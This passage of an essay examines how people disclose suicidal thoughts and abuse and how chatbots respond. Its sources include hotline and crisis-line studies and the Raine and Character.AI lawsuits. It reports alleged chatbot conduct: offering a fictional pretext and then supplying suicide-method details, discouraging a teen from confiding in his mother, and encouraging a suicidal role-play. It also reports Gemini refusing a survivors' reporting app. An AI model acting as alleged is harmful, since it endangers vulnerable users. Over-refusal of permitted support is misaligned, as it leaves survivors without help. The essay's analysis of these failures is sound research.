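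The reactions survivors receive are also linked to what they do next. DePrince, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Social Reactions and Women's Decisions to Report Sexual Assault to Law Enforcement*, studied 213 women who had told a community service about a recent assault. Those who also reported it to the police had received more practical help from friends and family, and had less often faced reactions such as being treated differently. The help may have made it easier to go to the police, or going to the police may have persuaded friends and family to help.

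Catton, Dorahy and Yogeeswaran (2023), in *Disclosure of Sexual Victimization*, ran an experiment with 142 students in New Zealand. The students typed an account of something they were ashamed of and sent it to a fictitious clinical psychologist. A program sent back a validating reply, an invalidating reply or an error message. The students could then change their account and choose whether to send it to the same psychologist or a different one.

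The type of reply had no significant effect on either choice. Only 14 students changed their account, half of them after an invalidating reply. Those seven mostly added reasons for their feelings instead of hiding what had happened. The 14 felt more shame than the other students, but the group is too small to establish much.

This result gives only weak support to the idea that one cold reply teaches people to hide, but the test was mild. Catton and colleagues told the students not to write about anything traumatic and did not give them the option of silence, which the women in Ahrens's study chose. A stranger's brief reply also matters less than a mother's or a priest's.

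*Recipients of Suicide-Related Disclosure*, a study of people who had survived a suicide attempt, suggests that telling someone might bring some net benefit even when the listener reacts badly, although it also warns of immediate harm.

### When a listener has to report

In the United States, many professionals must report suspected abuse to the authorities, and in 18 states every adult must report suspected abuse of a child. Lippy, Jumarali and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence*, studied how these laws affect people whose partners abuse them. They analysed survey answers from 2,462 adults who were waiting to chat with the National Domestic Violence Hotline in 2015.

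Fear of a report had stopped 35% of them from asking at least one person for help. They had most often avoided a relative or friend (29% of those who gave details) or a medical or mental health professional (27.5%). Many feared that the police would arrest their partner, who might then take revenge or leave the family without an income. Mothers often feared losing their children.

Some listeners had warned survivors that they would have to report what they heard. Of the 341 survivors who received a warning, 61% changed what they said. Among those who did, about a third withheld information or misrepresented what had happened, and 23% stopped seeking help. One survivor "left out any physical parts of abuse towards children", which is what the law is meant to get people to report. Only 2.5% responded by telling everything.

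These answers complicate the popular remedy of explaining the rules, which Blanchard's clients wanted from therapists and clinicians have proposed in similar form for chatbots. Explaining a rule reassures people only if it is less frightening than they had imagined. A client may say more after learning that therapists rarely send people to hospital, but a mother who learns that her doctor must call child protection services may say less. She still deserves the warning, because otherwise she would trigger a report without knowing it.

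About 8% of the survivors said that someone had reported what they shared. Just over half of these said the report had made things much worse, and 2% said it had made things much better. These figures may overstate the harm, because people whose lives improved after a report had less reason to contact a hotline in 2015. The sample would also have missed people who had given up on help altogether. Lippy and colleagues also openly oppose this kind of state intervention.

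Other survivors have been less hostile to the laws. Lippy and colleagues cite a study in which few survivors opposed mandatory reporting outright, though nearly two in five would have been less likely to go to a shelter if they had known it would report them. *Mandatory Reporting of Domestic Violence*, based on surveys of 388 women, warns that weak methods in earlier research make it hard to tell whether the laws protect women or put them at greater risk.

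### Crisis lines that send help without consent

The fear of losing control also affects crisis lines. The 988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2023) requires counsellors to call emergency services, even without the caller's consent, if a suicide attempt is under way or if a caller at imminent risk can't or won't take steps to stay safe. The policy describes this as a last resort.

*What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) reports figures from centres that answered almost two million calls over four years. The centres sent emergency services on 2.0% of calls. They recorded 16,402 involuntary dispatches, or about 0.8% of all calls. In another 5,578 cases, emergency services couldn't find the person, and the records don't show whether that person had agreed to the dispatch. Dispatches without consent therefore made up between about 0.8% and 1.1% of calls.

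Many more people worry about it. Drapeau cites a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults in which 41% feared that calling 988 would bring the police, 40% that they would have to go to hospital, and 23% that they would end up in jail.

The low average doesn't make these fears irrational, because it includes everyone who calls for a less urgent reason. When counsellors judged that a caller was at imminent risk, they sent help without the caller's consent about a quarter of the time. In 2007, one centre sent emergency services on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%, and callers had no way of knowing which kind of centre would answer.

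The case for intervening is strong. Drapeau describes a study from 2003 and 2004 in which researchers listened to calls at American crisis centres. A suicide attempt was under way in 33 of the calls. Counsellors sent emergency services in only six of these, and did nothing to start a rescue in another ten. These failures led to the Lifeline's first guidelines on imminent risk.

In *The Problem With 988*, Leigh, Latty and colleagues (2024) call for crisis lines to stop intervening without consent. Their campaigning report, which the peer support hotline Trans Lifeline helped fund, draws on 210 survey responses and 26 interviews with people who had lived through mental health crises. They argue that a police visit can lead to violence, forced hospital treatment and lasting distrust of hotlines. The 988 Lifeline (2024) partly agrees on the last point, acknowledging that involuntary intervention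 can cause trauma and shame and discourage people from seeking help again.

A crisis line's policy could save some callers and frighten others away, so the number of successful rescues isn't enough to judge it by. The people who never call are hard to count. Some chatbot users share the fear that keeps people from calling crisis lines.

### Moderators who edit posts from people in crisis

Some mental health forums employ trained moderators who have to protect both a suicidal poster and everyone reading the post. Perry, Lamont-Mills and colleagues (2022), in *I Want to Be Stepping in More*, interviewed 15 of these moderators from three organisations. Most had backgrounds in fields such as counselling, psychology or social work, but their employers allowed them only to identify people at risk and refer those people to crisis services. One moderator had just helped someone who felt let down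 after hours on the phone with a crisis team, and she could only suggest going back to the same team.

The moderators edit or remove details that could endanger other readers, such as methods of suicide. They have a good reason for this, and they explain it to the author. But one moderator called the experience "incredibly shaming" for people who had chosen their words carefully and meant no harm. Some authors get angry, and others withdraw. On the morning of one interview, a man had written to say he was disheartened and would not come back.

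Chatbot users and clinicians have suggested that refusals would hurt less if the system explained them kindly. The moderators' experience suggests that a kind explanation from a trained human doesn't always prevent the hurt. However, this is the moderators' view of how forum users felt, because Perry and colleagues did not interview any users.

### Asking about a friend

Someone can test how a listener reacts before deciding whether to tell. They might ask what a teacher would do if a pupil said that her father hit her, or describe the problem as a friend's. If the listener reacts badly, the speaker still hasn't said that it happened to them.

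Communication researchers have described for decades how people test a listener's reactions as they disclose. Petronio, Reeder and colleagues (1996), in *Disclosure of Sexual Abuse by Children and Adolescents*, found that young people sometimes told their story in small pieces, judging each reaction before they went on. Afifi and Steuber (2009), in *The Revelation Risk Model*, include gradual and indirect approaches among the strategies people use to reveal secrets, so disguise can be a step towards telling.

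A listener who demands to know whether the friend is real takes away the safety that let the person ask. The listener may also be wrong to suspect that the friend is invented. Rodriguez and colleagues found that three-quarters of people with suicidal thoughts tell someone, so many people really do have a friend to ask about. A better reply would answer the question about the friend and add that the same advice applies to anyone, including the person asking.

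The test works less well on a chatbot. A teacher who responds kindly to a hypothetical pupil will probably respond kindly to a real one. But several models tested by Stamatis and colleagues answered questions about "someone" more directly than questions about "me". If a chatbot does this, a good answer about a friend is weaker evidence of how it will treat a confession.

### Fiction as a way of coping

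People also write fiction about terrible events without wanting to confess anything or test anyone. Greenberg, Wortman and Stone (1996), in *Emotional Expression and Physical Health*, examined whether writing such fiction could benefit them. Earlier experiments had found that people who wrote about their own traumas sometimes had better health afterwards. One explanation was that they had worked through a real memory. If so, writing about an invented trauma shouldn't help.

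The researchers randomly assigned college women who had experienced a trauma to write about that trauma, an imaginary one or something trivial. Each woman in the imaginary group received a trauma that had happened to a woman in the real group, and wrote about it as if it were her own. The two groups therefore wrote about the same kinds of events, but only the women in the real group wrote from memory.

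Over the next month, both trauma groups made fewer doctor visits for illness than the group that wrote about trivial things. Right after writing, the women who imagined a trauma were less depressed than those who described a real one. The women who wrote about their own trauma also reported more fatigue and avoidance later. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that imagining a trauma might help people practise managing strong emotions or see themselves as able to cope.

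This was a single study of students with a short follow-up, and the women did not write fiction about their own lives, as someone who invents Anna might. It is still evidence against treating a painful story as less valuable than a disclosure. A person might write about Anna because she wants some distance from her own memories, and a chatbot that kept asking whether Anna was really her would take that distance away.

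### A simple model of the choice

People who do use a story as a disguise seem to weigh the help they hope for against the reaction they fear. A simple model can make this choice explicit. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A person tells a story instead of disclosing when:

p_S·V_S − c > p_D·V_D − k

S stands for the story and D for the disclosure. p is the chance of a useful reply, and V is how much that reply is worth. c is the burden of the disguise, including the effort of inventing a character. k is the harm from a bad reaction, weighted by how likely the person thinks that reaction is.

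Suppose a useful reply is worth 10 after a disclosure but only 6 after a story, because advice for Anna fits the user less well. The first row of the table assumes that a disclosure gets a useful reply half the time and a story 90% of the time, and that c and k are both 1. Each of the other rows makes the changes described in its first column:

| Situation | Value of telling | Value of the story |
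|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 | 0.9 × 6 − 1 = 4.4 |
| Better replies to disclosures (p_D = 0.8) | 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 | 4.4 |
| Better replies to disclosures, but more fear (p_D = 0.8, k = 5) | 0.8 × 10 − 5 = 3 | 4.4 |
| Worse replies to stories (p_S = 0.8) | 4 | 0.8 × 6 − 1 = 3.8 |

At the starting values, presenting the situation as fiction is slightly better than disclosing it. Disclosing becomes the better choice once p_D, the probability that a disclosure gets a useful reply, rises above 0.54, and it is much better at 80%.

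The third row shows that good replies are not enough if the person is frightened. A k of 5 could describe someone who sees a 10% chance of a forced hospital stay and rates that stay as a loss of 50. If they learned that the chance was actually 1%, k would fall to 0.5 and telling would be worth 7.5. Blanchard's clients were asking for roughly this kind of information when they wanted to know what would happen if they were honest.

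A company could also discourage disguise by giving worse replies to stories, as in the last row. The person would then tell the truth but end up with 4 instead of 4.4, and novelists would get worse replies too.

The model leaves out silence, which the women in Ahrens's study chose, and assumes that people know their chances. It also assumes that a story is a poor substitute for telling, but Greenberg and colleagues' results suggest this is not always true. V_S could be higher than V_D for someone who gets more out of writing about Anna than talking about herself.

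#### What disguise does to detection

People in danger are also harder to find when they disguise their disclosures as fiction. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 stories about suicide, and 20 of them are about the user. If 30 people who would have spoken openly write stories instead, the share that are about the user rises from 2% to 4.9% (50 of 1,030). Treating every story as a disclosure would still be wrong about 95% of the time.

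A detector that caught 80% of the real cases and wrongly flagged 10% of the other stories would raise 98 false alarms both before and after the change, but the number of real cases it missed would rise from four to ten. The six extra people it missed are among the 30 who would otherwise have said openly that they were in trouble.

The company now has more reason to screen stories, because more of them are real. But if the screening leads to alerts or refusals, people may disguise their stories more heavily or stop writing them.

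Computer scientists study similar problems under the name strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which an institution chooses a rule for sorting people, and people then spend effort or money changing how they appear to get the result they want. For example, if a school admitted children according to the number of books at home, parents might soon buy books that nobody read. A rule that works well on old data can therefore fail once people respond to it.

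An institution can make its rule stricter to allow for this, but *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) shows that stricter rules also make it harder for people who already deserved a good result to get one. Screening stories for hidden confessions could similarly make things harder for novelists and people who write fiction to cope.

The comparison with a school is imperfect. Parents who buy books they don't read want a place that the school would rather give to another child, whereas a suicidal person who writes about Anna may be avoiding help that the company wants them to have. The company can therefore make this disguise less common by offering help that people fear less, an option the school doesn't have.

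## Individual cases: lawsuits, survivors and developers

In one lawsuit, parents allege that ChatGPT gave their suicidal son dangerous information after he said it was for a story. On a developers' forum, the maker of an app for rape survivors complained that Google's Gemini had stopped answering the app's users. Such cases show that something can happen, but not how often. Almost no conversations with chatbots about suicide become public. Those that do are usually made public because someone has died, and a lawsuit quotes only the messages that the lawyers chose.

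### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. Most of what they allege happened while Adam was writing openly about himself, although the case is well known as an example of fictional framing in a real crisis.

According to the *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. By December he had told it that he found the possibility of suicide calming, and by March 2025 he was writing that he intended to die. ChatGPT suggested that he seek help and continued the conversation.

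The lawyers allege that ChatGPT was the first to bring up fiction. While discussing suicide methods in March, it offered to help with realism if Adam was asking as a writer, and added that it was also there for him if he had personal reasons. When he asked for more detail, it resisted at first and gave him crisis resources. After he said he was working on a character, it answered.

In the lawyers' view, Adam learned from the offer how to get around the safeguards. Some users in Tang and colleagues' study wanted chatbots to ask a clarifying question before refusing, and the offer was close to that. But when a question names an acceptable reason, the user also learns which reason to give.

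There was plenty of evidence that Adam was not asking as a writer. According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software had flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm by the time he died, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. If these figures are right, the software detected signs of the crisis months before Adam mentioned a character, and that one remark then outweighed everything he had disclosed.

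Fiction explains only part of the case. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT gave Adam information about several methods without a fictional pretext, and that in their last conversation it kept helping after he admitted what he was planning. They also allege that it advised him against confiding in his mother. When he wrote that he wanted someone to discover his plan and stop him, it allegedly urged him to keep the evidence hidden. Better detection of false stories would not have prevented any of this.

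The family puts much of the blame on a change in OpenAI's instructions. Early versions of ChatGPT refused to answer questions about self-harm. In May 2024, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the model to give users a space to feel heard and not to change the subject or leave the conversation. The lawyers say that requiring a chatbot to keep engaging with self-harm without reinforcing it is an "unresolvable contradiction." eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* cites a member of OpenAI's safety team who said that users find it jarring when a chatbot cuts them off.

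The two instructions are compatible in principle, since a crisis counsellor can stay on the line without explaining methods. But OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) summarises its answer to the court. The company said that Adam had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, and that it had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. He had also told ChatGPT that people close to him ignored his cries for help. OpenAI also argued that he had misled ChatGPT by saying his requests were for a character, and that he had broken the company's terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed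 to act".

Both sides could be right about the messages, since ChatGPT may have recommended help 100 times and also given the answers that the lawyers quote. But recommending help doesn't make dangerous information safe. The argument that Adam misled ChatGPT would be stronger if he had lied to harm someone else, because safeguards against suicide exist to protect the user, including one who lies to get around them.

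OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint contained selective quotes from chats that needed more context. It gave the transcripts to the court under seal and later reported that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

No verdict has settled these disputes. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment while the facts emerged, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). The families were still fighting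 in court on 1 December 2026, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

### A role-play on Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in 2024, aged 14, after becoming romantically attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued its developer, Character Technologies, alleging that he had told the character about his suicidal thoughts. In their last exchange, by her account, he talked of coming home to the character and it encouraged him. Sewell was talking about his death, though within the story this was a reunion.

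Adam Raine allegedly mentioned a character to get an answer, whereas Sewell needed no pretext because the whole conversation was a role-play. A model that just continues a love story tends to give whatever reply suits the plot. To protect the user, it has to recognise when a line in the story is also a statement about the person typing it.

Character.AI reminds users that they are talking with fictional characters, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). The reminder may help someone who has begun to believe that a character is real, but it does not help the system distinguish a user's actual distress from fiction.

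Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment's free speech protections covered the chatbot's output. This early ruling decided whether the case could go ahead, not whether her account was true. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the role-play contributed to Sewell's death.

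A company could respond by ending any role-play that turns dark, but that would affect people like Isabel, who used role-play to hear her estranged father forgive her. It could also cut off teenagers who approach a disclosure through a scene before speaking about themselves. A gentler option is for the chatbot to step out of the story, ask how the user is, and offer to resume if there is no sign of danger.

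### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, told ChatGPT openly about her suicidal thoughts, and it discussed them with her. She died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT therapist called Harry, which her best friend found on her laptop months after her death. According to her mother, Laura Reiley, her parents, best friend and human therapist did not know how much danger she was in.

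ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs a connection to a trained person, and that chatbots don't provide one. OpenAI replied that it trains ChatGPT to recognise signs of risk, refuse harmful information and direct people to a trusted person, a professional or a local crisis service.

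Reiley believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. This is almost the reverse of the complaint that chatbots turn people away. A chatbot that responds attentively at any hour might make it easier to put off a harder conversation with a parent or a therapist.

No one can know whether Rottenberg would have told someone else, such as her family, if ChatGPT had refused to talk to her. Many therapy clients were already hiding suicidal thoughts from their therapists before chatbots existed.

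OpenAI's later Trusted Contact scheme is aimed at this kind of situation, but users have to name the contact in advance. Someone determined to hide her thoughts from everyone she knows may never sign up. Alerting a relative without the user's agreement would reach more people like her, but it could discourage them from confiding in the chatbot.

### Survivors of abuse

Some survivors of abuse have reached human support through a chatbot. eWeek's *ChatGPT as a First Step in Reporting Organised and Ritual Abuse* (2026) summarises a Guardian report on calls to Britain's National Association for People Abused in Childhood. The association's chief executive, Gabrielle Shaw, said that over the previous six to 12 months some callers had said they were referred by ChatGPT, which they had been using for "therapy and exploration".

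These accounts are especially easy to mistake for fiction. Richard Fewkes, who directs the Hydrant Programme, a British police programme on child abuse, said that the ritual elements can sound "fantastical", which has made the accounts easier to dismiss. A chatbot that engaged only with accounts it rated as plausible might turn these callers away. ChatGPT evidently discussed the subject with some of them and then directed them to a suitable charity, which is strong evidence that chatbots don't always refuse to discuss such accounts.

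It is weaker evidence about how most survivors fare. The charity hears from people ChatGPT referred to it, but not from anyone who gave up after a refusal. The article gives no figure for these referrals. It reports that 1,310 of the charity's 36,700 calls over nine years mentioned organised or ritual abuse, but that total includes calls from people who had never used a chatbot.

Shaw also described a sustained 18-month rise in reports of ritual abuse. ChatGPT may have helped some survivors find words for what had happened to them. It may also have encouraged some users' mistaken beliefs, as models sometimes do with delusions. The number of calls isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, and neither would justify refusing to listen. A chatbot can take someone's distress seriously and suggest a specialist charity without saying every detail is true.

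#### An app for rape survivors

The complaint about Gemini, by contrast, is that it was too restrictive. In *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, posted on Google's developer forum in 2025, a developer described an app that turned survivors' own accounts into structured reports for the police, lawyers or therapists. The developer wrote that after an update, Gemini refused to engage or produced empty boilerplate, even when users had turned off every filter. Therapists who had begun using the app were asking what had gone wrong.

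If the filters really were off, the refusals probably came from the model's training or from a safeguard that developers cannot adjust. A report for the police also needs explicit detail, which tends to trigger safety systems.

The complaint relies on the developer's own account, and the developer had a commercial interest in restoring the old behaviour. Another forum user pointed out that the new Gemini was a preview version, meant for testing rather than finished products. That is a fair objection to building a service for vulnerable people on it. But a second developer complained that Google had redirected requests for an earlier version to the new one without warning. If so, survivors could have lost a service they relied on without its developer changing anything.

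#### A counselling chatbot

In *Building chatbot that needs to respond to user messages that are censored*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, ziqizhang described a similar problem with a chatbot for people who had experienced harassment at work or university. Some of their stories could be disturbing enough to trigger OpenAI's content filter, which had already happened a few times in experiments. In one case the message was about self-harm, but a program simulating a user wrote it, so it was not a real disclosure.

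The developer considered using another model to tone down users' messages before OpenAI's model received them. Survivors could then write openly, and the model might refuse less often, but the changes could also remove details that show how much danger someone is in. A person who described a violent threat could get advice suited to an unpleasant argument.

Another developer, who had worked on a voice agent for domestic violence hotlines, suggested that worrying words should alert a human instead of triggering a block. This could help survivors if there are enough people to answer the alerts and the survivor wants one of them involved.

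Both developers' complaints show that safety systems may obstruct services for survivors. Neither developer compared a true account with an invented one, so the complaints don't show whether the same systems would have accepted the material if it had been presented as fiction.

### Why fixing one failure can worsen the other

In the developers' complaints, systems turned away accounts that were true or were meant to stand for true ones. In the Raine and Garcia lawsuits, systems allegedly continued with a fictional purpose or story while a real person was in danger. A company that responds to only one of these failures can easily make the other more common:

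| Change | Effect on true accounts | Effect on crises presented as fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse whenever suicide or abuse comes up | Turns more people away | Prevents dangerous answers but also ends the conversation |
| Accept any claim that a request is fiction | Gives people a reason to disguise their accounts | Misses more crises |
| Relax the rules for anyone who claims to be a survivor | Turns fewer people away | Gives people another false claim to make |
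| Treat every dark story as a confession | Makes disguise less useful | Finds more crises but interrupts many writers |
| Withhold dangerous details in both cases and keep talking | Turns fewer people away | Does less harm when a crisis goes unnoticed |

The first four changes rely too heavily on one decision. A system that can only engage or refuse must first guess whether a story is real. The last change, which resembles OpenAI's safe completion, avoids some of that guessing.

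One of the Raines' demands is close to this approach. They want the court to order OpenAI to make ChatGPT refuse questions about methods of self-harm and to verify users' ages, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (2025). ChatGPT could refuse those questions and still talk with people who feel suicidal. Going back to refusing all discussion of suicide, which the complaint presents as a lost protection, would turn away many people who only want to talk.

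Withholding instructions would not have made ChatGPT encourage Adam to confide in his mother, or connected Sophie Rottenberg with a trained person. A company still has to decide when to offer help, interrupt a role-play or alert someone, which requires judging whether the user is in danger.

A user's history can help with that judgment. If the complaint's figures are right, OpenAI could have noticed Adam without making its classifier more sensitive, because 23 messages scored above 90% before he died. By 10 March he was openly describing suicidal thoughts, so a reviewer who read his messages would have had good reason to doubt that his question later that month was for a story. But a survivor who used a counselling app every week might also collect many flags without being in immediate danger, so the number of flags alone would be a poor reason to restrict her conversations.

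If AI systems used a person's history to decide whether to give them dangerous details, suicidal people who want those details would have a reason to hide their thoughts. Withholding the details from everyone removes that reason. The systems could then use the history to decide how much support to offer, which gives people less to lose by being honest, provided they aren't afraid of the support.
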